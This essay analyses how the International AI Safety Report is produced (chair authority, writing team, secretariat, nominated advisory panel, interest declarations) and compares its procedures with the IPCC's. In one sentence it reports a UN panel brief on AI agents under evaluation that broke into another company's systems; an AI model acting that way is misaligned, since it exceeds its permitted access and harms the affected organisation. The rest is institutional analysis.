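# How the International AI Safety Report Is Produced, and How Its Procedures Compare with the IPCC's

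## Where the report came from and the standard it is measured against

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks and includes chatbots and coding agents. It covers what these systems can do, the risks they pose and methods for managing those risks. The British government commissioned it after an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition. Two full editions have appeared, in January 2025 and February 2026, along with an interim version and two short supplements.

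The report is a scientific assessment. It evaluates existing research, without new experiments, and sets out what that research supports for decision-makers such as ministers, officials and regulators. A review article in a journal does something similar for other researchers, who can look up the papers and catch mistakes. An official reading a chapter on AI and cyberattacks usually can't do that, which is why the official needs an assessment.

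*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a study of how scientific information reaches decision-makers, describes readers who cannot assess the science themselves as judging credibility "by proxy". They look at how the process ran, who took part and which organisations stood behind it. Most readers of an assessment can inspect only its procedure, so whether they find it persuasive depends largely on the rules about who writes, who reviews and who has the last word.

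### From one commissioned report to a series

On 1 November 2023, the governments at Bletchley Park issued a joint declaration committing to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of "frontier AI", roughly the most capable models of the day. The next day the UK, as chair, announced that the countries present had agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the subject. Those present were 29 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union.

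The chair's statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), is the closest thing the report has to a founding charter, and is less than a page long. The UK commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, to chair the work. Representatives of the countries would advise, and the UK would provide the staff. The report would summarise the best existing research instead of producing new material, identify where more research was needed and make no policy recommendations. The statement mentions sustaining a shared understanding as capabilities grow, but it commits to only one report, to be published before the next summit. It does not commit any government to accepting the findings.

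It is fair to measure the report against the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, because the report's own sponsors invoked the comparison from the start. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, told the delegates that the IPCC had inspired the idea. Three months later, on 1 February 2024, the UK government published rules for the new report, and the accompanying press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, also named the IPCC as a source of good practice.

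The principles and procedures appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Their two objectives are to promote a shared, up-to-date understanding of the safety of advanced AI and to do so through syntheses of the scientific literature. Nine principles follow. The process should be open and publicly known, except for confidential and classified matters. Reports should cover the capabilities and risks in scope comprehensively, draw on experts with a range of views, weigh technical and socio-economic evidence impartially, and disclose their sources and contributors' interests. They should make clear where experts agree and explain any disagreements. Because the field moves fast, writers may use sources that have not been peer reviewed if the sources are of high quality and they acknowledge the limits of the evidence. The last principle rules out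 policy recommendations.

The remaining pages describe the organisation meant to pursue these aims, in which the chair has the final say over the text. The government limited the rules on organisation and procedure to the first report, which it planned in two instalments, and intended to review and update the whole document before any further report. The document is published on a UK government web notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), whose change log shows only one amendment up to July 2025, a new list of advisers. Preparation of the 2026 edition was by then well under way, and the public rules were still those from February 2024.

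The first instalment, the Interim Report, was on schedule. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* gives its publication date as 17 May 2024, and the AI Seoul Summit received it that month. According to the report, 75 experts contributed. The second instalment was due in the last quarter of 2024 but came out on 29 January 2025, still in time for the Paris summit in February, and took the name the series has kept. The text of the 2025 edition puts the number of experts at 96. The UK government, which sponsored the report, rounded this up to 100 on the edition's web page, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and described all of them as having written it.

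That description is too generous, because the totals include advisers and government nominees as well as writers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that "over 100" experts contributed in some way to the 2026 edition, while the team that wrote the text had a little over 30 members.

Two Key Updates came out between the full editions because a yearly report could not keep pace with the field, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025) dates the first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, to 15 October 2025, and its *Second key update* (2025) dates the second, on technical safeguards and risk management, to 25 November. The 2026 edition, still the latest, appeared shortly before a summit in India, on 3 February 2026 according to PR Newswire's *2026 International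 AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The Australian government's pages on the Key Updates, last revised in June 2026, still listed two.

Since then, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has made the news, and it is easy to confuse with this body because Bengio co-chairs it. The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, with 40 expert members. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported its first publication on 1 July 2026 and named the other co-chair, Maria Ressa. On 21 September, the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a shorter brief about an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The panel has its own mandate and a wider remit that includes culture,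 child safety and human rights. Bengio and colleagues present the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report as a complement to the panel.

### The IPCC

The IPCC's members are governments. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and any country that belongs to the WMO or the UN may take part. The fact sheet *What is the IPCC?* (IPCC, 2024) put the membership at 195. When the US government announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw, the IPCC replied that participation stays open to every WMO and UN member, with or without a formal announcement. Delegates meet in plenary at least once a year. According to the IPCC, they settle the budget and the scope and outline of each report by consensus, and they elect the chair and the bureau, a steering group that gives scientific and technical guidance. Hundreds of scientists volunteer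 their time to write the reports. Thousands more people comment on drafts, and review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments. Like the writers of the AI report, these authors assess published research and do no new research themselves. The seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, 35 years after the IPCC was founded, so the first six cycles averaged about six years each.

Once the authors have finished, the text goes back to the governments for endorsement. *How does the IPCC approve reports?* (IPCC, 2024) distinguishes three levels. Governments *approve* a summary for policymakers, the short document most officials read, by agreeing on it line by line with the authors in the room. They *adopt* a synthesis report, which combines the separate volumes of a cycle, by agreeing on it section by section. They *accept* the long underlying chapters as a comprehensive, objective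 and balanced view of the subject, without debating each sentence. After acceptance, authors may change a chapter beyond minor editing only to make it consistent with the approved summary.

### What an outsider can check

Good science does not guarantee that anyone will use an assessment. Cash and colleagues explain why in terms of credibility, salience and legitimacy. An assessment has *credibility* if readers perceive its information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It has *salience* if they see it as relevant to the choices they face; a farmer needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall. It has *legitimacy* if they perceive the process as unbiased and fair, with room for the values and concerns of the different parties. All three are perceptions, so governments can disagree about whether the same assessment has them.

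A shortfall in any one of the three can make the effort fail. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which addressed questions of little interest to its main intended audience, the countries in the biodiversity convention. Those countries largely ignored the result. The IPCC's founders prioritized credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but delegates from developing countries began to ask why so few of their own scientists were involved.

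Cash and colleagues extended the argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concluding that efforts to connect science with action are more likely to work when they raise all three qualities together. Their evidence came from more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later article on eruption warnings. Case studies can show what tends to accompany success, but they can't isolate the effect of a single rule, such as publishing review comments. The cases in the 2002 paper (water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts, fisheries) are also very different from AI. The framework is therefore best used as a guide to where trust can break down.

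The National Academies in the United States have argued that an assessment may need credibility only among scientists if its sole purpose is scientific consensus. When there is substantial political interest in the outcome, it also has to satisfy people concerned with the policies that might follow. The International AI Safety Report faces the harder task of satisfying both groups, because rules for AI affect large companies and rival states.

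A *credibility marker* is a procedural feature that gives outsiders a reason to trust an assessment they cannot check themselves. Nine markers follow fairly directly from Cash and colleagues' account and from IPCC practice, though Cash and colleagues offer no checklist and any selection involves some judgement. Several of the nine support legitimacy or salience as much as credibility in the narrow sense.

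- *Independence and balance of the authors.* Readers look at who took part. They can ask who picked the writers, whether anyone with a stake in the findings could overrule them, and whether the list of names spans disciplines, regions and opinions.
- *Declared interests.* People discount a finding when they think "interests" rather than "science" settled it. If contributors publish their employers, funding and shareholdings, readers can judge for themselves how far to worry.
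- *Open review.* Any review can catch errors. An open one also lets outsiders see what the critics objected to and what the authors did about it. Under the procedure in the review fact sheet of the IPCC (2024), authors write a response to every comment on the first and second drafts, for later publication.
- *Stated standards of evidence.* This means a public rule on which sources count and how writers should weigh them. It matters more in AI than in most fields, since so much of the evidence has not been through peer review.
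- *Consistent treatment of uncertainty.* If "likely" means one thing in the chapter on cyberattacks and another in the chapter on jobs, nobody can compare the two. IPCC authors use calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary for degrees of likelihood and confidence. Opponents of an assessment tend to seize on its uncertainties, and that is harder to do when the authors have already stated them on a common scale.
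- *Recorded dissent.* Without a record of objections, an outsider can't tell real agreement from an argument that somebody lost in private.
- *Government acceptance.* When governments formally endorse a text, they find it awkward to disown the findings later. Endorsement also shows other countries that the process gave their representatives a hearing.
- *Correction of errors.* Over time, Cash and colleagues point out, users ask whether the scientists got it right. Some answers will be no, and readers then need a known route for reporting a mistake and a public notice once the authors have fixed it.
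- *A lasting mandate.* Organisations with a history of valid results gain credibility from it, and building such a history takes years. A body that depends on one sponsor's renewed goodwill may not get them.

Strengthening one of these markers can weaken another. Cash and colleagues observe that involving decision-makers makes experts more likely to answer useful questions, but also makes readers more likely to suspect that politics shaped the answers. Keeping the scientists separate has the opposite effects. The two models differ most visibly in government acceptance. IPCC delegates agree on the wording of the summaries, while governments in Bengio's process nominate advisers who comment on drafts but approve nothing. An assessment may therefore lack one marker because its designers gave it up to protect another, and a simple count of markers would not show this.

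## The chair, the writers and the secretariat

No government approves the International AI Safety Report, so the chair has final authority over it. Under the UK government's principles and procedures, the chair is responsible for each report from start to finish and makes the final decision on its scope, writing group membership and content, including the published wording. The chair also appoints the senior advisers and runs the meetings of the Expert Advisory Panel, the body of nominated advisers. If the panel cannot reach consensus on a point, the chair decides.

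These powers reinforce each other, because a chair who has picked the topics and the writers will seldom need to overrule anyone on wording. The IPCC divides them, with governments controlling the outline and the wording of the summary, and the bureau picking the authors.

The IPCC also elects its chair. Under the election procedures of the IPCC (2023), governments nominate the candidates and each country's delegation has one vote in a secret ballot. The winner needs more than half of the valid votes, and if no candidate gets that many, the leading two go to a second ballot. The chair serves one term, roughly the length of an assessment cycle, and can stand again only if the member governments allow it. If the chair resigns, a vice-chair takes over until the next session elects a successor. The other 33 seats on the bureau are divided by region, including eight for Europe, seven for Africa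 and six for Asia.

The AI report's procedures include no method for choosing or replacing a chair and no term of office. The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair the first report and later announced that he would continue for 2025.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) criticised the UK for setting these procedures unilaterally and giving the chair full editorial control. The paper grew out of an expert workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School in July 2024. It is not hostile, and Kwan Yee Ng, one of the Interim Report's writers, co-wrote it. The UK government describes the procedures as agreed by the chair and the panel. The two descriptions could both be accurate, because the government announced the panel and the principles on the same day, which left the panel little room to negotiate them beforehand,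 but the panel may have agreed to them later.

### Who writes the text

Drafting starts with the writers of individual sections. For the 2026 edition, they included Tiancheng Hu, a PhD student at the University of Cambridge, who held the title of "Section Writer" and co-wrote the section on current capabilities. Hu was one of 24 members of the writing group. They worked alongside four core writers and under three chapter leads and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, who answered to Bengio. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then combines the sections into a single draft for the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Everyone from the writers up to the chair considers the resulting comments.

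The procedures give the chair alone the final say on wording, whereas Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under the chair's leadership. The two accounts are compatible unless there is a strong disagreement. If Bengio and a chapter lead disagreed strongly about a paragraph, Bengio would have the final say under the procedures. A disclaimer in the same edition states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other individual contributor.

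The writing team of the 2026 edition had 33 members, not counting the chair. Adding the chair, two advisers to the chair, 24 senior advisers and 32 panel seats gives 92, short of the "over 100 independent experts" the edition credits. The rest most likely come from the 70 or so people it thanks as informal reviewers. For the UK government's 2025 edition, one chair, 30 writers, 32 senior advisers and 33 panel members add up to exactly the 96 experts credited. In both editions, about a third of the experts wrote the text. "Independent" is a loose description of the whole group, since the panel includes serving officials.

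The senior advisers are established researchers who guide the writers and review the draft. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The two advisers to the chair, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, had the narrower job of helping to plan the 2026 edition between February and July 2025. Privitera had been lead writer of the 2025 edition and Mindermann its scientific lead. Thirteen of the 33 writers had also written for that edition.

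The following counts use the affiliations that each edition lists. The country figures are approximate because some of the organisations work across borders.

| Writers, excluding the chair | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 30 | 33 |
| *By type of institution* | | |
| Universities | 17 | 14 |
| Nonprofits and think tanks | 9 | 12 |
| Other research institutes | 3 | 4 |
| Government agencies | 0 | 1 |
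| Independent | 1 | 2 |
| *By location of institution* | | |
| United States | 16 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 11 |
| Canada and continental Europe | 6 | 7 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2 | 1 |
| Independent or unclear | 1 | 3 |

Between the two editions, the team became less academic and the UK's share of it doubled, from a sixth to a third. This is awkward for an international report with a British sponsor, although a writer's nationality and place of work can differ. Neither edition lists a writer who works at a company building frontier models.

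The team is least diverse in geography. Only two writers in 2025 and one in 2026 worked at institutions outside Europe and North America, and none in either year worked at one in Africa, Latin America or India. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that 42% of authors on the IPCC's next assessment work at institutions in the global south, which Tandon defines to include China. By that definition, the share of the AI report's writers was about 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. The senior advisers widen the range a little, with at least four of the 24 in 2026 working at institutions in Brazil, Chile or China.

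The IPCC achieves its wider spread through a much larger and slower selection process. Scientists put forward their own names or those of colleagues to a "national focal point", usually in a ministry, which sends a selection to the IPCC. Britain's is in its energy department, according to the UK government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025). Observer organisations can also nominate people. The bureau then chooses among the nominees, weighing expertise, range of views, region, gender and previous IPCC experience. The IPCC's *Principles and Procedures* also allows it to add people it knows through their publications. In August 2025 the IPCC announced 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees, a little over one in six.

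This method gives governments some control over who becomes an author. Tandon reports that the usual federal nomination process in the United States was disrupted before the latest selection. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the American climate and weather agency, had eight authors in the previous assessment and has one in this one, a scientist who retired in April 2025. The method also takes time. The authors chosen in August 2025 were due to first meet in December, and the IPCC expects their reports to start appearing in mid-2028. Planning for the 2026 edition of the AI report began in February 2025, and the report was published a year later.

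### The secretariat and its missing home

The secretariat's work makes a yearly schedule possible. Its staff handle writer recruitment and advise the chair on whom to pick. They form and convene the panel, collate its comments, coordinate the edits that follow, and advise the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. They have no vote on the content, but because they condense comments from 30 governments for a busy chair, they have some influence over which ones the chair notices.

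The secretariat for the 2026 edition consisted of nine people from the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute to which Bengio belongs. Mila's share has grown since the Interim Report, when it had one named member alongside a UK government secretariat. It had two of the ten members for the 2025 edition.

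British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which says it receives £66 million per financial year for all its work. The procedures set no budget for the report, and the contributor lists do not show who pays the staff at Mila or whether the writers receive a fee.

The British state also owns the text. The Interim Report is Crown copyright, the ordinary status of a UK government publication. The 2025 and 2026 editions are labelled "Crown owned", which covers work by people outside government who have transferred their rights to the Crown. Ownership gives the government little control over how the report is used after publication, because an open licence allows anyone to copy, translate or adapt it with acknowledgement. It matters more because it can make the report look like a government publication. The first two versions had numbers in the technology department's research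 series, although the report has since moved from the government's website to its own.

The UK government agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settle on a "suitable long-term international home". There is no public sign that they have chosen one. The 2026 edition came from the same two institutes, is under Crown ownership and gives a UK government address for enquiries.

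Part of the reason may be that every obvious host has a serious flaw. Pouget and colleagues assessed three candidates for competence, independence, global inclusiveness and robustness, meaning the ability to keep operating during political and commercial disputes.

- The network of national AI safety institutes would keep the staff close to current technical work. They rated it strong on robustness but weak on inclusiveness, because its members were few, mostly wealthy and friendly with one another, and China was not among them.
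- The OECD has long experience of yearly expert reports, and they rated its competence strong. It has 38 generally rich member countries, though, and it could probably not bring China in as an equal partner.
- The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, did best on independence and inclusiveness. Its funding often comes project by project, which is a poor basis for an annual report.

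They advised against the UN as host because they expected UN hosting to reduce the report's technical depth and expose it to politics. They preferred a separate UN process with governments closely involved. Their fallback was to keep the British arrangement until another body could take over, and that arrangement is still in place more than two years later.

### How independent the writers are

In his forewords to the Interim Report and the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the UK had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists writing the report. On a web page, the UK government makes the stronger claim that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition. This cannot be literally true, because government nominees commented on the drafts, and on the same page the government praises the valuable input of industry leaders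 in the review. A more defensible claim is that nobody outside the writing team could impose a change.

The rules support that narrower claim, because no clause allows a minister or an official to edit the text. Bengio's career and reputation also do not depend on the British government. If it broke its word, he could resign in public, which would embarrass it badly.

Pressure can still affect the report without a veto. The institute that employs most of the secretariat belongs to a government with its own AI policy and high hopes that AI will bring economic growth, and a British minister contributes a foreword to each edition. The institute also has its own interests, because it tests leading models before release and works closely with the companies that make them. The report devotes a whole chapter to how well such tests and safeguards work. In May 2024 the UK AISI listed the Interim Report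 among its "products". Bengio, the report's chair, sits on the institute's advisory board, and its staff also advise him.

There is no evidence here that anyone softened a finding to please the host. But the assurances of independence come from the chair and the sponsor, the two parties whose relationship is in question. Outsiders have few ways to check those assurances.

The IPCC has a milder version of the same problem. Its central secretariat works for the WMO and the UN Environment Programme, but each working group relies on a technical support unit hosted by the country of one of the group's co-chairs. The units' professional staff must disclose their interests before they start, as authors do. The AI report's procedures contain no such requirement for its secretariat.

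### Declarations of interest

The procedures do contain a principle that reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". So far, the reports have applied this by printing contributors' names and employers. The opening pages of the Interim Report and both full editions list no shareholdings, consultancies or sources of research funding, and there appears to be no public register of such interests elsewhere.

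The lists do include notes on a few changes of job. The UK government's Interim Report notes that Paul Christiano served as a senior adviser before joining the US AI Safety Institute, and that Pascale Fung did so before joining Meta, one of the companies whose models the report covers. The 2025 edition repeats the note about Fung and adds one about Olubayo Adekanmbi, who had moved to the company EqualyzAI. The notes are useful because they show that the advice came before the new job, but they give no dates and do not cover what would have happened if an adviser had been negotiating with a company while commenting on a draft.

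The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy (IPCC, 2024) defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or create an unfair advantage for someone. Current interests include a pending application for a particular job, but not the possibility of applying for one. The policy covers the chair, the rest of the bureau, the main authors, the review editors and the professional staff of the support units.

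Before starting work, IPCC authors fill in a form about their employment, consulting, research support, investments, patents, expert testimony and unpaid positions. The bureau of the relevant working group examines the form, and authors report any changes every year. An author with a conflict can sell the relevant investment or stay out of the affected decisions. An author who can do neither normally cannot take part. In exceptional cases the IPCC may keep an author whose contribution is unique, but its conflict-of-interest committee must then disclose the conflict publicly and give its reasons.

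The committee has at least used its powers in small ways. According to the IPCC (2018), every bureau member had filed an annual update by the committee's October 2013 meeting, and the committee asked one co-chair to clarify how her role as co-chair related to her work as a government representative.

The IPCC keeps the forms confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends, so outsiders cannot read its authors' declarations, just as they cannot read those of the AI report's writers. The IPCC differs from the AI report in that someone there has read each declaration and can exclude the author. This check is internal, since the committee consists mainly of the IPCC's own elected leaders, with two legal experts from its parent organisations. It is also fairly permissive. Tandon found an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco among the next assessment's authors, all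 of whom had been through the conflict-of-interest process. The AI report has no formal policy, but its writing team includes no frontier-company employees, so by that measure it has kept industry further away than the IPCC has.

The IPCC distinguishes a conflict of interest from a bias, which is a strongly held point of view. Someone who holds such a view but has nothing to gain from it has no conflict, and the remedy for bias is a team with different opinions. Under this distinction, Bengio's opinions about AI risk would count only as a bias. His affiliations in the 2026 edition also include LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. An IPCC chair with such a role would have to describe it on the IPCC's form, which covers nonprofit boards and outside research support, and the committee would judge whether it amounted to a conflict.

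### The case for and against one strong chair

Speed is the best argument for concentrating so much power in one person. The Interim Report appeared about six months after the UK commissioned it. A body with an elected bureau might still have been collecting nominations at that point. A single editor can also hold three chapters by 33 people to one standard and change the plan quickly when the field changes. Bengio narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition after a consultation, without needing every participating country to agree. His scientific standing probably also helps recruit advisers as eminent as Hinton and Russell.

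Pouget and colleagues also argue that scientists with editorial control can take on uncertain subjects, such as forecasts of future capabilities, that might become political disputes if governments did the drafting. This is a reason for independence from governments, which does not require a single chair. The paper itself recommends giving editorial control of a permanent report to an international group of academics.

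Bengio selects both the writers and the senior advisers who review their work. This is a weakness, because the report's judgements can be no better balanced than his choices. Each IPCC working group has two co-chairs, so each can challenge the other's strong opinions, and under IPCC rules at least one should come from a developing country. The AI report has no equivalent arrangement. Bengio also now co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which extends his influence to a second international assessment.

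Bengio also advocates policies publicly, though the report he chairs makes no policy recommendations. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, in September 2026, he called for licensing of frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance and international agreements.

A reader who opposes those policies has a fair reason to look harder at how the report weighs contested evidence. The advisers and panel members who might reassure that reader can object to the text but cannot outvote the chair. A fixed term, a rule for choosing a successor and published declarations of interest would make the report less dependent on trust in Bengio, and would take almost no time. A second chair with equal powers would reduce that dependence further, but both chairs would have to agree before anything was published.

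## The panel nominated by governments

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report and chose its chair. Other governments take part mainly through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts. Under the UK government's principles and procedures, each nation present at the Bletchley Park summit nominates one member, as do the European Union and the UN. That made 32 seats when the panel started in February 2024. The OECD nominated a 33rd member in time for the 2025 edition, although the published procedures still do not mention an OECD seat.

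The nomination rules require no scientific qualification, set no fixed term, and give the chair no stated power to refuse a nominee. Each government decides how to find its candidate and need not advertise the place or explain its choice. Selection for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more competitive. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* reports that three UN bodies reviewed an original pool of more than 2,600 people. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General recommended 40 candidates and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Balaraman Ravindran, of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, sits on both panels. India nominated him to the report's panel, and he joined the UN panel after the UN review.

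The procedures give seats to nations "present" at Bletchley Park, while the UK government's membership list of July 2025 refers to nations "invited". "Invited" fits better, since 30 countries have had seats and the summit chair counted 29 attending. Either way, the guest list for a two-day meeting in 2023 still determines which countries take part.

The procedures also call for a review of membership after each summit. So far these reviews have changed the nominees more than the countries represented. Between the Interim Report and the 2025 edition, the UK and Kenya replaced their nominees. By July 2025, five months after the Paris summit, the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and the OECD had new nominees, and the seats of Australia and the Philippines were vacant. Kenya's new nominee, Mary Kerema, had served as its interim nominee in 2024.

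Most members stay, however. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 32 panel members, of whom 25 also served for the 2025 edition, a much larger share than among the writers. The panel therefore remembers earlier arguments about the text better than the writers do.

### Who the nominees are

The counts below use the jobs or affiliations given in three official lists: the ones in the UK government's Interim Report and 2025 edition, and a separate one from July 2025.

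| Nominee's position | May 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official of a government or international body | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Researcher at a university or science academy | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Head or senior manager of a research or innovation body | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Company executive | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Member of an expert council that advises government | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Vacant | 0 | 0 | 2 |
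| Total seats | 32 | 33 | 33 |

Officials are the largest group in every list, and by July 2025 they held a little over half of the occupied seats. Some are scientists. Canada, New Zealand and the UK each nominated a chief scientific adviser. Others do legal or diplomatic work. Türkiye's nominee, for example, directs EU and foreign relations at the industry ministry. The first American nominee was Saif Khan, a senior adviser on critical and emerging technologies at the Commerce Department. By July 2025 Abby Warren, the department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology, held the seat.

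China has nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, throughout. Brazil, Chile, India and South Korea also chose academics. South Korea nominated Kyoung Mu Lee, an engineer at Seoul National University. The July 2025 list mistakenly describes Lee as technical adviser to the communications minister, which is the job title of Nigeria's nominee, so the table uses his affiliation from the UK government's 2025 edition. Some nominees head research bodies, including Antonio Krüger, who runs the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Nuria Oliver, director of the Spanish institute ELLIS Alicante.

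A few members could have been classified differently. Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe, for instance, was deputy head of a state research funder and counts here as a research manager, not an official. Two members changed category while on the panel. Bronwyn Fox of Australia moved from the national science agency to a university, and Andrea Monti of Italy was listed at a university in 2024 and as a legal expert in the prime minister's office in 2025. Monti's change and the new OECD seat raised the number of officials from 15 to 17.

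None of the nominees works for a leading American AI company. Arnold (2024) pointed this out in *An International AI Panel*, a blog post from the day after the launch, and added that academics and "political 'professionals'" dominated the list. The best-known company executive is Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony, whom Japan nominated. The other executives came from LobsterTel in Mexico and CirroLytix in the Philippines.

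It is unclear in what capacity these executives comment. Kitano, for example, could be giving a personal scientific opinion, Sony's view or something close to Japan's. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested avoiding this confusion in the UN's process by giving companies their own advisory council and allowing each working group to include up to three specialists with ties to industry.

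### What the panel does

The panel meets at least twice during the preparation of each report, and Bengio chairs the meetings. According to his foreword to the Interim Report, members first helped shape its scope and later commented on the full draft. They had to work quickly because the report was published only 15 weeks after the panel's launch. Members also see a near-final version, and any member who still objects to a point can have the objection printed.

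The procedures do not require minutes, attendance records or publication of the comments, so an outsider can't tell which members read the draft closely.

The panel's workload has grown since 2024. The panel gave feedback on two Key Updates and the 2026 edition, all published within four months, which is a lot of technical reading for officials with full-time jobs elsewhere.

Members have a second task, to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", which appears in the July 2025 list but not in the procedures. The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026*, for example, summarises the findings for an Australian audience and names the country's representative, Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, part of the national science agency. It also names four Australian organisations that contributed, including the Gradient Institute and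 Good Ancestors Policy.

This task fits a little awkwardly with the first. A panel member who will have to present the report to colleagues at home has a good reason to look for weak passages while they can still be changed. But after publication, the same member is promoting the report and is less likely to criticise it in public.

Descriptions of the panel's role have varied, and the earlier ones tended to exaggerate it. In the UK government's press release at the launch, Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". When the Interim Report came out, the UK government said the panel had overseen the work. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety chaired by Yoshua Bengio* (2025) went further and described all 96 experts as nominees of countries and international organisations, although only 33 were.

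The wording has been more modest since October 2025. Both Key Updates and the 2026 edition state that the panel "provided technical feedback only", and the second Key Update adds that it does not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach. This wording matches the procedures much more closely, although it slightly understates the members' role. They commented on scope in 2024, which is more than a technical matter, and the Irish nominee objected to the Interim Report's tone.

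### How many countries take part

Bengio and colleagues state that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition. In November 2025, the second Key Update still counted 30 countries, including the United States, which is absent from the 2026 panel.

The 2026 edition also refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is correct only as a combined count, since 29 countries and three organisations make 32. The phrase can easily be misread as "over 30 countries", but the panel has never had nominees from more than 30 countries.

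Even the correct figure is weak evidence of how far governments support the text. Nominating someone to comment on a draft is a much smaller commitment than endorsing the finished report, and a government can nominate someone without reading the report.

### What nomination achieves

The most practical benefit is access to ministries. In July 2025, officials held 14 of the 28 occupied national seats, so each draft reached someone inside 14 governments before publication. Officials are well placed to judge whether a chapter answers ministers' questions, which a university reviewer may miss even if they know the research better. Cash and colleagues call this kind of relevance salience.

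The panel also includes members from countries with no one on the writing team, among them Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and India. China has a seat too. Pouget and colleagues argue that political acceptance requires meaningful representation of the range of existing perspectives as well as scientific rigour. Commenting on a text that others have written is a fairly weak form of representation, but it is the main one available to most of these countries.

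Because governments nominate the panel, the writers also hear objections early. A nominee who finds a passage wrong or unfair can raise the problem while the writers can still correct it or explain themselves, before a minister discovers it at a summit. Ireland's complaint about tone reached the chair this way.

It is hard to know how much the comments have improved the text. Bengio wrote in the Interim Report that the panel's "diverse perspectives and careful review" had broadened and strengthened the report, but this is weak evidence because chairs usually thank their advisers. Published comments, shown alongside the changes they led to, would be better evidence.

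### What nomination does not achieve

IPCC delegates negotiate on behalf of their governments, whereas the experts whom governments nominate to the AI panel do not, and their comments bind nobody. The AI reports carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. India, for example, could reject a finding that its nominee, Ravindran, had helped to improve.

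Because of this independence, a professor can tell the chair that a paragraph is wrong without clearing the comment through a ministry, and can defend a finding that the ministry would prefer to soften. An official such as Warren probably has less freedom, but better reflects what the government thinks. The panel includes both kinds of member and calls them all "representatives", so readers cannot infer that a government agrees just because its member raises no objection.

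Because many of the panel's members are officials, their feedback is also probably somewhat less technical than the phrase "technical feedback" suggests. A lawyer can spot a misleading account of regulation but is unlikely to catch a flawed experiment on model safeguards. Officials may pass drafts to specialists in their own governments, which would solve much of the problem, but the procedures do not require it. Some officials also have jobs that involve promoting AI. Israel's nominee, Ziv Katzir, for example, heads the national plan for AI infrastructure. People in such jobs may notice when a draft neglects AI's benefits, but they may also be reluctant to see its risks described bluntly.

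The most serious limit is that most countries have no seat. The panel has never included more than 30 countries, about 15% of the IPCC's membership. Ten of the 30 are in Europe, counting Türkiye, and three are in Africa. The organisations' nominees do not really make up for this. Twenty-one of the 27 EU members have no nominee of their own and share one official from the European AI Office, and the UN's nominee is its technology envoy, who works for the Secretary-General.

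Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that the participating countries were largely high-income. Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* stresses legitimacy as well as credibility, as Cash and colleagues do. Oweke previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, more than four times the number of countries on the panel. Most of the bloc's governments had no say in the International AI Safety Report and have little reason to regard it as theirs.

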